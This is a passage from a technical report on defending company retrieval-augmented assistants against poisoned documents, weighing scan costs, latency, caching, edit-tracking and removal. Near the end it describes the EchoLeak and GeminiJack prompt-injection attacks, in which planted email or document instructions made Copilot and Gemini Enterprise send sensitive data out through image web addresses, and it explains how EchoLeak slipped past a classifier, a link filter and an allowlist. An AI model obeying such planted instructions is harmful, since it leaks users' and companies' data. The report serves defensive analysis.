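| Microsoft Prompt Shields, per Turbo360 | Undated | $3,800 | $190 | $7.60 |
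| Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge | Until December 31, 2026 | $2,835 | $142 | $5.67 |

Part of the gap between AWS and Google comes from rounding. AWS bills a 500-character chunk as a whole text unit, so chunks twice as long would cost the same $800 to scan, while Google's charge would double to $256. The defender could put two short chunks into one unit, but would then get one verdict for both.

These prices change quickly. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80% cut to the price of the content filter, to $0.15 per 1,000 units, from December 1, 2024. Scanning the 10 million chunks would have cost $7,500 before the cut. Prices also vary by region. As of July 13, 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* listed the content filter at about €0.26 per 1,000 units in its European cloud, or roughly €2,600 for the full scan.

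Unlike a query-time screen, an ingestion scan can wait for cheaper computing time. AWS charges half price for running certain language models in batches. Using GLM 4.7 Flash, a small model on the AWS list, to judge all 10 million chunks would cost about $270 at the standard rate or $135 in a batch, under the same assumptions as the Gemini row. However, the model may be too small to judge them well.

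AWS charges $1.00 per 1,000 searches in its managed retrieval service. Screening ten passages per search for prompt attacks would add $0.80 to that.

All of these services look for instructions and other harmful text, so none would flag a €400 hotel limit. AWS also sells a check on whether the model's answer follows from its sources, at $0.10 per 1,000 text units. This wouldn't help either, because an answer of €400 follows from a passage that gives €400.

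### How long people wait

Checks also take time. A query-time screen delays every answer, while an ingestion scan only makes new documents searchable later, which often matters to nobody.

In their October 2026 study, Kumar and Sahaym timed the filters on one desktop processor without a graphics card, with ten passages per question. The times are averages over thousands of questions. The last column shows each average multiplied by 50,000.

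| Filter | Time per question | Machine time per day, 50,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction filter | 7,258 ms | 101 hours |
| Perplexity filter | 503 ms | 7 hours |
| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues) | 487 ms | 6.8 hours |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 125 ms | 1.7 hours |
| RAGDefender | 19 ms | 16 minutes |

Patil puts a typical RAG query at about 500 ms. On that estimate, the perplexity filter would double the wait, TrustRAG's first stage would add 25%, and RAGDefender would add about 4%. A GPU would probably make the slower checks much faster. The RAGDefender figure may be too low, because Kumar and Sahaym probably timed it with a small embedding model instead of the 1.5-billion-parameter one used in the RAGDefender paper.

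The contradiction filter is slow because it compares passages in pairs. Ten passages make 45 pairs, each taking about 160 ms. Twenty passages would make 190 pairs and take around half a minute. The formula assumes a fixed time per passage, so it underestimates how fast this filter's running time grows with k.

The perplexity filter takes about 50 ms per chunk, so it would delay a 50-chunk travel policy by 2.5 seconds at ingestion. Scanning all 10 million chunks would take 5.8 days of machine time. The defender could split the work across ten machines and finish in about 14 hours, without slowing any answers.

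Provenance checks take much less time because they run once per document. Patil estimates about 6 ms per document: 5 ms to normalise the text, 1 ms to compute its fingerprint and 0.1 ms to verify the signature. At 50 chunks per document, the 10 million chunks come from 200,000 documents, which would take about 20 minutes to check. These are round numbers from software that simulated its signatures, but the total would still be small if they were ten times too low.

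Checks that compare a new document with the whole collection get slower as the collection grows. Patil estimates that comparing one new document with a million embeddings takes about 50 ms on an ordinary processor. If the time grows in proportion, comparing it with 10 million would take half a second. Comparing each chunk with all those already indexed would take about 29 days of machine time for an index of 10 million, against 7 hours for one million, because ten times the chunks require a hundred times the comparisons. For large batches, Patil suggests approximate search, which finds most of the nearest embeddings without looking at all of them. A filter like RAGDefender avoids the problem because it compares only ten passages, however large the index is.

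Patil's estimate of 10 ms of added delay per query also includes 5 ms for these comparisons. But he says elsewhere that they run only on newly arrived documents, so the delay per query should be nearer 5 ms.

Paid services also limit speed. AWS News' *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) gives a limit of 50 calls and 200 text units a second for the content filter in two US regions, as of February 2025. If each chunk is one text unit, scanning 10 million chunks would take about 56 hours at one chunk per call, or about 14 hours at four. Screening ten passages of that size per question would stay within the limit up to 20 questions a second, but a full-speed scan sharing the same allowance could delay live answers.

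Software between the application and the detector can add further delay. According to *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, the documentation for a gateway called AISIX, the gateway splits text longer than 10,000 characters and sends the pieces to Microsoft's detector one after another, with no overall time limit. Ten short passages fit in one call, but 50 would need three. By default, the gateway also blocks the request if the detector fails or times out, so an outage leaves employees without answers if screening happens at query time, but only delays new documents if it happens at ingestion.

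### Storing verdicts

If a detector doesn't use the question, it should give the same verdict each time it runs on the same text, so the system only has to run it once on that text. The system computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the chunk's text and looks it up in a table along with the detector's version. If it finds an entry, it reuses the verdict. Otherwise it runs the detector and saves the result. The hashes take little space. At the 32 bytes that Patil gives for a standard hash, 10 million would take 320 MB.

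With this table, the defender can skip the initial scan and check each chunk when a question first retrieves it. The number of checks then depends on how many different chunks the questions retrieve. It can't exceed N unless the detector or the index changes.

At AWS's $0.08 rate, screening 50,000 questions a day for a year would cost $14,600 without stored verdicts and at most $800 with them. At 2,000 questions a day, the year would cost $584 without stored verdicts, and about $58 with them if each retrieved chunk came up ten times on average. The saving depends on how much people's questions overlap, which a company can measure from its search log without running a detector.

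The table also makes some rescans unnecessary. When someone edits a chunk, its hash changes, and the system checks the new text the next time a query retrieves it. When the defender upgrades the detector, the old entries no longer match, and the system rechecks only the chunks that queries still retrieve.

The hash has to cover everything the detector reads, which for some classifiers includes the text around a chunk. If the hash covered only the chunk, an attacker could get "Delete all previous output" approved in a disk utility's manual and then reuse it in a news item. Storing the detector's score instead of a yes or no also lets the defender change the threshold without running the detector again.

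A verdict that depends on the question or on the other retrieved passages can't be reused for a different question, but much of the work behind it may be. Computing perplexities probably takes up most of RAGuard's 487 ms, and these depend only on the passage. The system could store them and recompute only the passage's similarity to the question, which the retriever has usually already computed. TrustRAG and RAGDefender could likewise reuse the passages' embeddings, though they would have to group the passages again for each question.

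A defender can also make a verdict reusable by leaving the user's question out of the classifier's input. Rai's classifier raised more false alarms without the question, but that may be acceptable for a busy system because each chunk is then checked once instead of at every retrieval.

Stored verdicts also shorten the wait for everyone except the first person whose question retrieves a chunk. A newly planted passage has no stored verdict, so the system must finish checking it before answering, or that first person gets the poisoned answer. The defender can avoid some of the waiting by running last month's questions overnight and checking the chunks they retrieve.

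### What false alarms cost

A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 100,000 clean chunks in a scan of 10 million. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take 833 hours and cost $25,000 at $30 an hour, more than 30 times AWS's charge for the scan.

Very little of that work would turn up an attack. If the index held 100 poisoned chunks and the detector caught every one, the reviewer would see 1,000 clean chunks for each poisoned one. The defender could leave all the flagged chunks out of the index without review, but some of them might hold the only copy of a company rule.

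At query time, the same 1% rate affects far more than 1% of questions, because the system retrieves ten passages for each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that a question loses at least one clean passage is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. That is roughly 4,800 of 50,000 daily questions, or 190 of 2,000.

With a 1% error rate per retrieved passage and ten passages per question, between 1% and 10% of questions must lose at least one passage. Errors probably cluster here too, because passages retrieved together often come from the same document or share a layout. In the extreme case, the check would wrongly flag either all ten passages or none, so only 1% of questions would be affected, but those would lose all ten.

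If the detector ignores the question, a wrongly flagged clean chunk is missing from the same answers whether a scan keeps it out of the index or a screen removes it after retrieval. After a scan, the retriever fills the gap automatically because the chunk isn't in the index. With a screen, the system has to fetch extra passages to fill the gap, and checking 12 to keep ten means 20% more checks.

The amount of review does differ. A full scan produces all 100,000 false alarms, including those on chunks that nobody will ever retrieve. Checking each chunk when it is first retrieved would produce only about 7,300 in a year if questions reach 730,000 different chunks, as in the example above. But the review then has to happen while the company is using the system, and each flagged chunk stays out of every answer until someone clears it.

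The real false-positive rate may also be far from the intended one, as it was for the outlier test DRS. At the 10.3% that Kumar and Sahaym measured, a scan of 10 million chunks would flag about a million. If the errors were independent, about two thirds of questions would lose at least one clean passage at that rate.

A more expensive detector can recheck the flagged chunks. Under the table's assumptions, Gemini 3.8 Flash would classify 100,000 of them for about $28 at the introductory price. If it cleared nine in ten, human review would fall from 833 hours to 83. It might also clear some real attacks, particularly if the attacker has included text addressed to the detector.

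## What happens when documents arrive or change between scans?

An ingestion scan checks a document's text at one moment, but the model may read the document weeks later, after someone has edited it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Suppose a company keeps its travel rules on an internal wiki. On Monday morning the page gives the Berlin hotel limit as €150 and passes its scan. That afternoon someone changes the limit to €400, and on Tuesday an employee asks what the company pays for a hotel in Berlin.

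Whether Monday's verdict still applies depends on how the system gets its text.

| How the system gets the text on Tuesday | What the model reads | Does a verdict cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| From an index that hasn't synced since the edit | €150 | Yes, Monday's |
| From an index that synced and rescanned the page | €400, unless the rescan refuses it | Yes, the new one |
| From an index that synced without a rescan | €400 | No |
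| From the live wiki page, which the index only helped to find | €400 | No |

An index that lags behind the wiki protects the employee here only by luck. If the wiki had held the false figure on Monday and someone had corrected it that afternoon, the index would still return €400 on Tuesday.

If the system records approvals by page address, a sync can skip the rescan after an edit, because the address stays the same. The €400 figure then enters the index under the approval that the scanner gave the €150 version. If the system fetches the live page, an ingestion scan offers no protection unless the system compares the live text with the text it scanned. Public web pages raise the same problem on a larger scale, because their owners can change them at any time.

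### How quickly an edit arrives

*Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026) measured an index that polled its source for changes every two seconds. A change took an average of 0.9 seconds and at most 2.0 seconds to enter the index.

Larger systems can be nearly as fast. *PULSAR* (Constable, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system at Mubadala Investment Company that covers about 2.4 million pages of deal documents. Over seven days, the system processed 50,368 changed pages, and the median change became searchable after 2.0 seconds. In the busiest hour, with 5,491 changed pages, the slowest took 328 seconds. The ingestion steps the paper describes don't include a security scan.

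When edits arrive within seconds, a nightly scan would leave an edit made at a random time unscanned for 12 hours on average. An attacker who knew the schedule could edit a document just after the scan and have nearly 24 hours before the next one. The scan therefore has to start whenever the sync brings in a change.

Syncs that rely on edit notifications can also miss edits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which discusses indexes of program code, recommends periodically comparing the whole index with its source to catch missed edits. It says the evidence doesn't support any particular interval between comparisons, so a company has to choose its own.

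### One changed number in each of 20 documents

In version 1 of RAGShield, Patil tested an attack in which an insider replaces 20 documents already in the collection with copies that each have one number changed. The similarity between the edited and original texts was 0.9964. The attack succeeded 17.5% of the time, a rate that presumably counts questions, since 17.5% of 20 documents isn't a whole number.

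With all its checks on, the same system had stopped every insider attack that added new documents. Replacing an existing document probably gets around those checks because the signature is valid, the embedding barely changes, and the insider has overwritten the document that would have contradicted the false number.

The overwriting may also explain why 17.5% is higher than the 8–13% that version 1 reports for attacks with no defence. An added document has to compete with the original for a place in the results, but overwriting removes the original, so the model may have nothing else to read on the subject.

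Patil recommends pinning a hash of each approved document, verifying documents again later, and requiring a new attestation when one changes. A hash shows that the text has changed, but a person or another process has to decide whether the change is legitimate.

### Tying the verdict to the exact text

A system that stores scan verdicts by hash to save money can use the same hashes to detect text that has changed since its last scan, and treat that text as unscanned. It can compare the hashes during a sync or just before it puts a live page into the prompt.

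If the hash of a live page doesn't match, the system can scan the page on the spot, drop it, or use the last approved copy. For a wiki, the approved copy is probably the best choice, because the employee still gets an answer that is at worst slightly out of date. The software should hash the extracted text rather than the whole page. Otherwise a visitor counter or today's date would cause a mismatch every time.

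The system has to hash exactly what the model will read. *LiveVectorLake* (Prajapati, 2026) describes an index that hashes each paragraph after removing differences in white space and capitalization. This avoids work on trivial edits, but it would let an attacker change the capitals without triggering a new scan. For example, base64 text is case-sensitive, so an attacker could submit a string that decodes to nonsense, then change only its capitals so that it decodes to an instruction. The attack is far-fetched, but a company can prevent it by hashing the unaltered text.

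Moving a paragraph can do as much harm as editing it. If someone moves "The limit is €400" from a heading for Zurich to one for Berlin, the paragraph's hash stays the same. Prajapati's index also records each paragraph's position and would mark the moved one as changed. But its rules, taken literally, would also mark every paragraph below a newly inserted one as changed. Including the heading in each paragraph's hash would catch the move with fewer unnecessary rescans.

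Comparing hashes can't catch a page that was already poisoned when it passed its first scan. The text hasn't changed, so the hash still matches and the page stays wrongly marked as safe.

### Rescanning only what changed

A system that knows which text has changed can scan only that text. In Constable and colleagues' system, one week's changes came to about 2% of all pages. At AWS's price of $0.08 per 1,000 text units, scanning those pages would cost about $4 if each fitted into one unit, compared with $192 for the whole collection. The actual cost would be several times higher because a full page takes up more than one unit. This system also stores pages as images, so it would have to extract the text before scanning it.

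The saving depends on how finely the system detects changes. In Prajapati's test, hashing each paragraph meant reprocessing 10–15% of the content at each update, against 85–95% for a standard method that reprocesses every changed document in full. The test used 100 synthetic documents in five versions on a laptop, and its figures are hard to reconcile. It ended with about 1,200 current paragraphs and a history of 12,000, but the history would hold only about 1,900 if 15% had changed at each of the four updates. The percentages are best treated as rough.

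Some systems rebuild their entire index instead of updating it incrementally. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public database. It can check a shared folder every fifteen minutes and rebuild the index if any file's hash has changed. For a small collection, scanning every document at each rebuild may be simpler than tracking which ones have changed.

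Scanning only new and changed documents works for a check that reads one document at a time, such as an instruction classifier. It works less well for a check that compares documents, because a change to one can make the result for another out of date. If the wiki is the only source for the Berlin limit, RAGShield's register of numbers would mark €400 as unverified and let it through. If the finance department publishes a handbook next month that gives €150, the wiki page becomes suspicious even though it hasn't changed. A system that scans only changes would check the handbook and might flag it instead of the wiki page. To avoid this, the system should recheck all documents that make claims about the same subject whenever one of them is added or changed.

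A rescan can also use the previous version of the document, which the first scan didn't have. A simple comparison of the two texts shows that €150 has become €400. The defender could have a person review every edit that changes a price, a limit, a bank account or a contact address, and let spelling corrections through.

In version 2 of RAGShield, Patil uses the timing of a change as further evidence. US tax authorities announce most new amounts in October or November, and the amounts take effect on January 1. The software keeps a calendar of such dates and flags changes made at other times. It classified all eight test cases correctly. Used alone against 100 attacks, it stopped 22, mostly ones that replaced the current figure with a previous year's. A company that reviews its hotel limits every January could similarly treat a change in June as suspicious, although an attacker who knew about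 the calendar would wait until January.

### Asking someone to approve the edit

Requiring a new signature after every edit would stop outsiders, but not the finance employee, who has a valid key.

A stronger rule requires a second person to approve each version of a document. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a document store that works this way, with separate roles for editors and reviewers. AI systems may read only published versions. Each entry in a document's history includes a hash of the content, author, time and version number. The entries form a chain, and rewriting an old version breaks it, which reveals the tampering but doesn't prevent it.

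With such a rule, the finance employee would need an accomplice or a careless reviewer. The wiki would keep showing €150 until the reviewer approved the change.

Sulpovar and colleagues tested a related problem, in which old versions of a document remain searchable next to the current one. Their system gave acceptable answers to 97% of 30 questions, against 90–93% for an ordinary keyword search, a difference of one or two answers. The test didn't include a malicious editor, so the case for second approval rests mostly on the argument above.

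People can't approve every change. At 30 seconds a page, reviewing the 50,368 pages that changed in a week at Mubadala would take 420 hours, the full-time work of about ten people. A company would have to limit second approval to documents that state rules or amounts, or to edits that an automatic comparison flags.

### When the detector improves

A better detector can find poison in documents that haven't changed since their first scan, so an upgrade requires rescanning them. That means scanning the whole collection again, unless the system checks chunks only when it retrieves them.

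The scan can take days, and the collection changes while it runs. On the third day, someone could edit a page that the scan cleared on the first. So the software has to queue the changes that arrive during the scan and check them with the new detector before the scan counts as complete.

A cleaner way to do this might be to adapt how the help desk rebuilds its index. It builds a new copy while the old one stays in use, then swaps the two. A defender could run the new detector on the copy, apply the queued changes and swap only when everything in the copy has passed. Until then, employees would still get results from the old index, including any poisoned documents in it.

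If the new detector finds poison that has been in the index for months, removing it doesn't correct the answers people have already received. Sulpovar and colleagues' store logs which version of each document an AI system read and when. The company could use such a log to find and notify the employees who had asked about Berlin hotels while the false figure was live. Without a log, it would know only how long the poisoned page had been available.

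### Changes made inside the index

All the checks so far miss an attacker who uses a stolen password for the vector database to change the stored text or embeddings directly. The source wiki page hasn't changed, so a sync that compares its hash with last week's skips it, and the false text can stay in the index until the next full rebuild. This attacker is stronger than the one this report otherwise assumes.

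In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) proposes signing each stored embedding so that later changes can be detected. He was mainly concerned with a different attack, in which an insider hides stolen data in embeddings and carries it out in a backup. He surveyed six vector databases and one search library and found that none natively checks whether a stored embedding has changed.

His system, VectorPin, creates a signed record called a pin as soon as the embedding model has produced a vector. The pin contains:

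- a hash of the source text
- a hash of the vector
- the name of the embedding model and the number of values in the vector
- the time and the identity of the signing key

A verifier with the public key can tell apart a forged signature, an altered vector, a different text and the wrong model. This distinction is useful because an altered vector suggests an attack, while a different text may only mean that someone edited the document and the index is out of date.

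Wanger suggests that the system could check only the signature when it retrieves a vector, and leave the full comparison to an hourly or nightly audit. But if an attacker changes the stored text from €150 to €400 and leaves the pin alone, the signature is still valid, so the poisoned text can again reach the model before the next audit. To prevent this, the system has to hash the retrieved text and compare it with the pin before the model reads it, which takes very little time for ten short passages. If the check fails, Wanger recommends removing the vector from search until the system has re-ingested the document from its source.

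VectorPin doesn't detect an edit made before the model computes the embedding. If the wiki contains the false €400 figure when the sync runs, the embedding service signs that text and later checks pass. An attacker who has the signing key or controls the signing service can also produce valid pins for anything.

Another weakness is that a pin doesn't show whether a text is still current. Wanger lists restored backups among the changes that a nightly audit would catch, but the audit would catch one only if the restored vectors no longer matched their pins. If someone restored last year's travel policy along with last year's pins, every check would pass. To detect this, the system would also need a list of which version is current. A pin can optionally include an identifier for the record it belongs to, which stops an attacker from copying a valid entry into another collection.

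### Whether new documents should wait for their scan

When a document is new, the system has no earlier approved version to show while the scan runs. The company can keep the document out of search until it passes, which delays useful information, or release it immediately and remove it if it fails, which exposes employees to unchecked text.

Software often already has a way to hold documents back from search. Constable and colleagues' system marks a document as complete only after it has indexed every changed page, and searches ignore pages from unmarked documents. A company could also require a scan before marking a document complete.

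In *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (October 2026), Xu and colleagues propose a compromise. New content becomes searchable immediately, but only until a deadline, unless a check approves it first. Each item has one of these states:

- **Provisional:** searchable, with a deadline, while the check is pending.
- **Trusted:** searchable, because the item passed.
- **Hidden:** not searchable, because the deadline passed before an approval.
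- **Revoked:** not searchable, because someone withdrew the item after its approval.

An item never passes just because its check ran out of time. If approval comes after the deadline, the item goes directly from hidden to trusted, without a second provisional period. If the approval and the deadline arrive at nearly the same moment, whichever the system records first takes effect, so a check that finishes in time but records its result late counts as late.

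A separate scheduler hides documents when their deadline expires. If the software that checks documents also had to hide them, the hide commands would wait in the same queue as the checks, and documents would stay searchable past the deadline whenever the queue was long. In a simulation with a severe backlog, documents stayed searchable for 50 times the deadline with a shared queue, and for about the length of the deadline with a separate scheduler.

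The scheduler doesn't delete anything. It changes a status flag in a small database beside the vector index, and the search software consults that flag. This gives the protocol's main guarantee:

E ≤ T + δ

An unchecked item stays searchable for a time E of at most T + δ, where T is the deadline and δ is the delay between the deadline and the moment searches stop returning the item. With T at one second and δ at 0.43 seconds, the limit is 1.43 seconds.

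The size of δ depends on how the system hides items. One method searches first and then discards hidden items, which takes effect almost immediately but can leave too few results. Xu and colleagues tested this method with 30% of the collection hidden and a search that fetched twice as many candidates as needed. Searches returned too few results 0.7% of the time when the hidden items were spread at random, and 8% of the time when they were concentrated on certain topics, as they would be after a large upload on one subject. Fetching four times as many candidates solved the problem in these tests.

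The other method makes the vector index skip hidden items during the search, so the search returns a full set of results. But with the index's looser settings for reading recent changes, items remained searchable after the deadline for a median of about 0.3 seconds and a 95th percentile of 0.38–0.43 seconds. With the stricter settings, no completed search returned a hidden item, but each of those test searches took about 0.4 seconds, so the tests couldn't have detected a delay shorter than that.

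### What the deadline achieved under backlog

The researchers planted six poisoned passages in a collection of 600 real newsgroup posts and repeatedly asked the eight questions the passages targeted. They did this with five sets of questions and poisoned passages, while the checks were running behind. A perfect stand-in for a detector issued the approvals, so the results measure only the timing. The deadline was one second.

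| Policy | Median poisoned retrievals | Clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 49 | Searchable at once |
| Release, check later, no deadline | 34 | Searchable at once |
| Release with a deadline | 7 | Searchable at once, then hidden until checked |
| Check before release | 0 | Searchable after 6.3 seconds |

The deadline limited how long poison stayed searchable. Poison was retrieved about seven times per second while searchable, and doubling the deadline to two seconds doubled the count to 14. During that time, a poisoned passage took one of the five places in the results and did as much damage as it would have without any protocol. When the checks kept up, the deadline made no difference, and both release-first policies allowed three poisoned retrievals.

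The clean documents fared worse than the table suggests. In every set, all six reached their deadline before anyone had checked them. They were searchable for a second and then disappeared, typically for 5.3 seconds. One document in each set hadn't returned by the end of the test. An employee who found a new page, searched for it again and got no result would probably think the system was broken.

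Based on these figures, a company document system should check documents before releasing them. When the checks kept up, this delayed a clean document by 0.62 seconds, and even the 6.3-second delay under backlog would hardly matter for a travel policy. Provisional release makes more sense for live news or service outage reports, which people need before a slow check can finish.

The right deadline also depends on how often people ask and how long review takes. If employees asked about Berlin hotels 24 times a day, spread evenly, a one-hour deadline would allow about one wrong answer. But if each document took a person a day to review, it would be searchable for one hour and then hidden for 23, which is little better than hiding it for the full day.

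The guarantee applies to each item separately, so an attacker whose passage expires could submit a slightly different copy and get another provisional period. With a one-second deadline and a new copy every second, some version of the poison would always be searchable. The protocol allows shorter deadlines for riskier items, so an operator could withdraw provisional release from a source that keeps submitting similar text. An attacker could also create the backlog by flooding the system with harmless documents, which would push legitimate documents from other sources past their deadlines. Xu and colleagues assume that attackers supply at most 5% of incoming content, so their tests don't cover a flood.

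### When a check approves poison

The deadline limits how long an item can stay searchable without a verdict. If a check approves a poisoned item, the deadline no longer applies, and the item stays searchable until someone discovers the mistake.

Xu and colleagues measured this by making the perfect stand-in approve some of the six poisoned passages. There were 7 poisoned retrievals when it approved none, and 9, 13 and 15 when it approved one, two and three. The test lasted a few seconds, but in a real system the approved passages would remain for weeks, so the total would keep growing.

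They then replaced the stand-in with the recorded decisions of D1, their own detector. In each run of 300 new items, D1 wrongly approved 38 and wrongly refused 29. All 38 were still searchable at the end, even under the policy that checks before release, because changing when items are scanned does not correct the detector's errors.

The wiki edit is an example. If the rescan approves the €400 figure, the page becomes trusted, and the damage then depends on how quickly the company can find the error and remove everything connected with it.

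### Removing poison after approval

To remove only the poisoned chunks, the system needs a record of where each chunk came from. Xu and colleagues store this record with every vector, listing its document, source, version, upload batch, embedding model and parent chunk. An operator can then withdraw one item, everything from one upload, or everything from one source. The system hides withdrawn items by changing their status, without rebuilding the index.

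In their test, all three scopes removed all the poison but differed in how much clean content they removed with it. The collateral loss was about 83% for removal by source, about 43% by batch, and 0% by exact item. These percentages come from a single workload and will depend on how much clean content shares a source with the poison.

Removing only the item looks best in that comparison because the researchers knew exactly which items were poisoned. A company usually doesn't. If it learns that someone stole a finance employee's password, it may know about one false page but not whether there are others. Xu and colleagues advise choosing the narrowest scope that the evidence supports. Here that probably means removing everything the account uploaded or edited since the theft. Removing everything the finance department has ever published would also remove the expenses handbook, which contains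 the correct limit for Berlin.

After an item is hidden, its vector can stay in the index's storage for some time, and copies remain in backups. Suppose the company removes the false page on Wednesday and the database fails on Friday. If the technicians restore Tuesday's backup, the page returns with the status "trusted". To prevent this, the system has to keep a record of each removal, called a tombstone, and apply the tombstones after every restore or rebuild for as long as any copy of the removed item exists. Xu and colleagues specify this procedure but didn't test a restore.

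The tombstones need a separate backup. If they are backed up with the index, restoring Tuesday's copy also restores Tuesday's list of removals, which doesn't include the false page. They should also refer to the document and its version instead of the stored vector, because a rebuild with a new embedding model creates new vectors.

Removed text can return from other places too:

- **The original source.** If the wiki still says €400, the next sync will bring the figure in again. A tombstone that blocks the exact text would stop it, but an attacker could avoid the block by changing one character.
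- **Version histories.** Prajapati's index keeps every old paragraph so that people can ask what a document said on a given date. A question about last Tuesday would correctly return the poisoned version that was live that day, unless the system distinguishes a withdrawn version from one that a newer version has replaced.
- **Stored search results.** A cache that looks up results only by the wording of a question can return the old passages after the index has changed, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns. The cache has to record which version of the index produced each result, or the system has to clear it after every removal.

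## How do the two checks work in company document systems?

A company search assistant answers from the sources the company connects to it, and people outside the company write much of that material. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can retrieve an employee's email, files, internal web pages and Teams chats. Gemini Enterprise, Google's equivalent, can read Gmail, Calendar and Docs. Companies that build their own assistants often add support tickets, partners' product documents and pages copied from suppliers' websites.

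| Source | Who can write to it | Can the writer change the text after it arrives? |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows an employee's address | No |
| Calendar | Employees, and outsiders who send invitations | Yes |
| Shared files | Employees, and outsiders who share a file with them | Yes |
| Support tickets | Customers and support staff | Usually only by adding replies |
| Internal wiki | Employees | Yes |
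| Copied websites | The site's owner, and sometimes its visitors | Yes |

AWS advises companies to ask who can edit a source before they ingest it. For a mailbox, the answer is almost anyone.

An ingestion scan works well for email because the text doesn't change after delivery. A shared file needs a new scan after every edit, because an outsider who owns it can add instructions later.

Mail from colleagues can also carry malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes Morris II, a demonstration worm that spread through AI email assistants. An instruction planted in an email entered a RAG database through one of these assistants, which then wrote new emails containing the same instruction and some sensitive information. Colleagues would receive such an email from a genuine internal address, so a rule that trusts internal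 mail would admit it.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw they called EchoLeak, which let an outsider steal data from Copilot by sending an employee a single email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished its fix in May, and the researchers published their report on June 11. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Aim Security described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

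The researchers' own account is Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The attack worked like this:

1. The attacker sends a long email divided into sections. Each section has a heading on a common workplace topic, such as leave or staff onboarding, and repeats the same instructions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about one of those topics, and Copilot retrieves part of the email along with internal material.
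3. The instructions tell the model to pick out the most sensitive information it has been given and put it in the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker.

The stolen data could include anything in the model's prompt, such as the chat history or files that Copilot had retrieved.

Microsoft already had a classifier that looked for planted instructions, a filter that removed links to outside websites, and an approved list of sites from which the browser could load images. The researchers got past the classifier by addressing the instructions to the employee and never mentioning AI. They then found a link format that the filter didn't recognise, and a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list that would pass the browser's request on to an outside server.

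Ravia doesn't say whether the classifier ran when the email arrived or when Copilot retrieved it. Moving it would probably have made little difference, since the wording that fooled it would have been the same. But a different kind of check might have worked at either point.

At ingestion, a scanner can check the whole email, which is much stranger than any one section because an outside sender is offering guides to several of the company's own HR processes, and every guide contains the same instructions. Comparing the sections would reveal the repetition, but the attacker could vary the text. With an OpenAI embedding model, the researchers showed that randomly changing a text's characters could lower its similarity to the original to 0.7. They expected a language model to still understand the altered text. A scanner that looked only for similar embeddings might therefore miss the repetition,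 although the odd spelling could itself be suspicious.

At query time, a screen could use the sender's identity without judging the wording. Ravia sees the core warning sign as an instruction from outside the company that refers to data from inside it. The software could block outside links and images in an answer whenever the retrieved passages include an outside email. It could also keep outside email out of any prompt that contains internal files, but then an employee couldn't ask Copilot to compare a supplier's email with the contract. Either rule works only if the system stored the sender with each chunk at ingestion. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, similarly proposes isolating parts of the prompt from each other, improving filtering and restricting the output.

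Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia doesn't say whether Microsoft fixed it by improving the classifier, the link filter or the list of approved sites. He writes that, to the researchers' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. His company sells a product meant to stop such attacks, so it has an interest in showing that existing defences fall short.

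The fix didn't end this class of flaw. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes another command injection in Copilot that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. Microsoft has also fixed it. It is unclear from the short description whether the attack came through a retrieved document.

### GeminiJack in Google's enterprise search

*GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* (Paganini, 2025) quotes Noma Security's report on GeminiJack, a flaw that Noma discovered in 2025. An attacker could hide instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared Google Doc. When an employee later made an ordinary request, such as a search for the company's budget plans, Gemini Enterprise retrieved that item and followed its instructions to search the company's other data for sensitive terms. It then added an image to its answer, with the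 results in the image's web address, and the browser sent them to the attacker when it loaded the image.

EchoLeak took information already in the model's prompt. GeminiJack also made the assistant look for more in every connected source it had permission to search. The employee still received the budget information, so nothing appeared to have gone wrong. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that Google said Noma's description was accurate and that it had mitigated the flaw.

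An ingestion scan could have checked the text when the attacker shared the document or sent the email. Instructions to search for salaries and load an image from an outside site have little to do with a budget plan, so a classifier might have flagged them. If the attacker had hidden the text from readers, comparing the visible page with the extracted text would have exposed it. Noma's account includes no test of either method.

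A query-time screen could have inspected the document when the employee's search first retrieved it, and it could also have detected that a question about budgets had led to a search for salaries. Google Cloud now has a control that works roughly this way. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, the company's platform for AI agents compares each action an agent proposes with the user's intent and a set of written rules before the action runs. Because this control checks the action, it doesn't depend on recognising the planted text.

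Screening only the first set of passages isn't enough for an assistant that runs several searches. In SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, Sasi Levi of Noma says effective detection requires inspecting everything that enters the model's context, including tool output.

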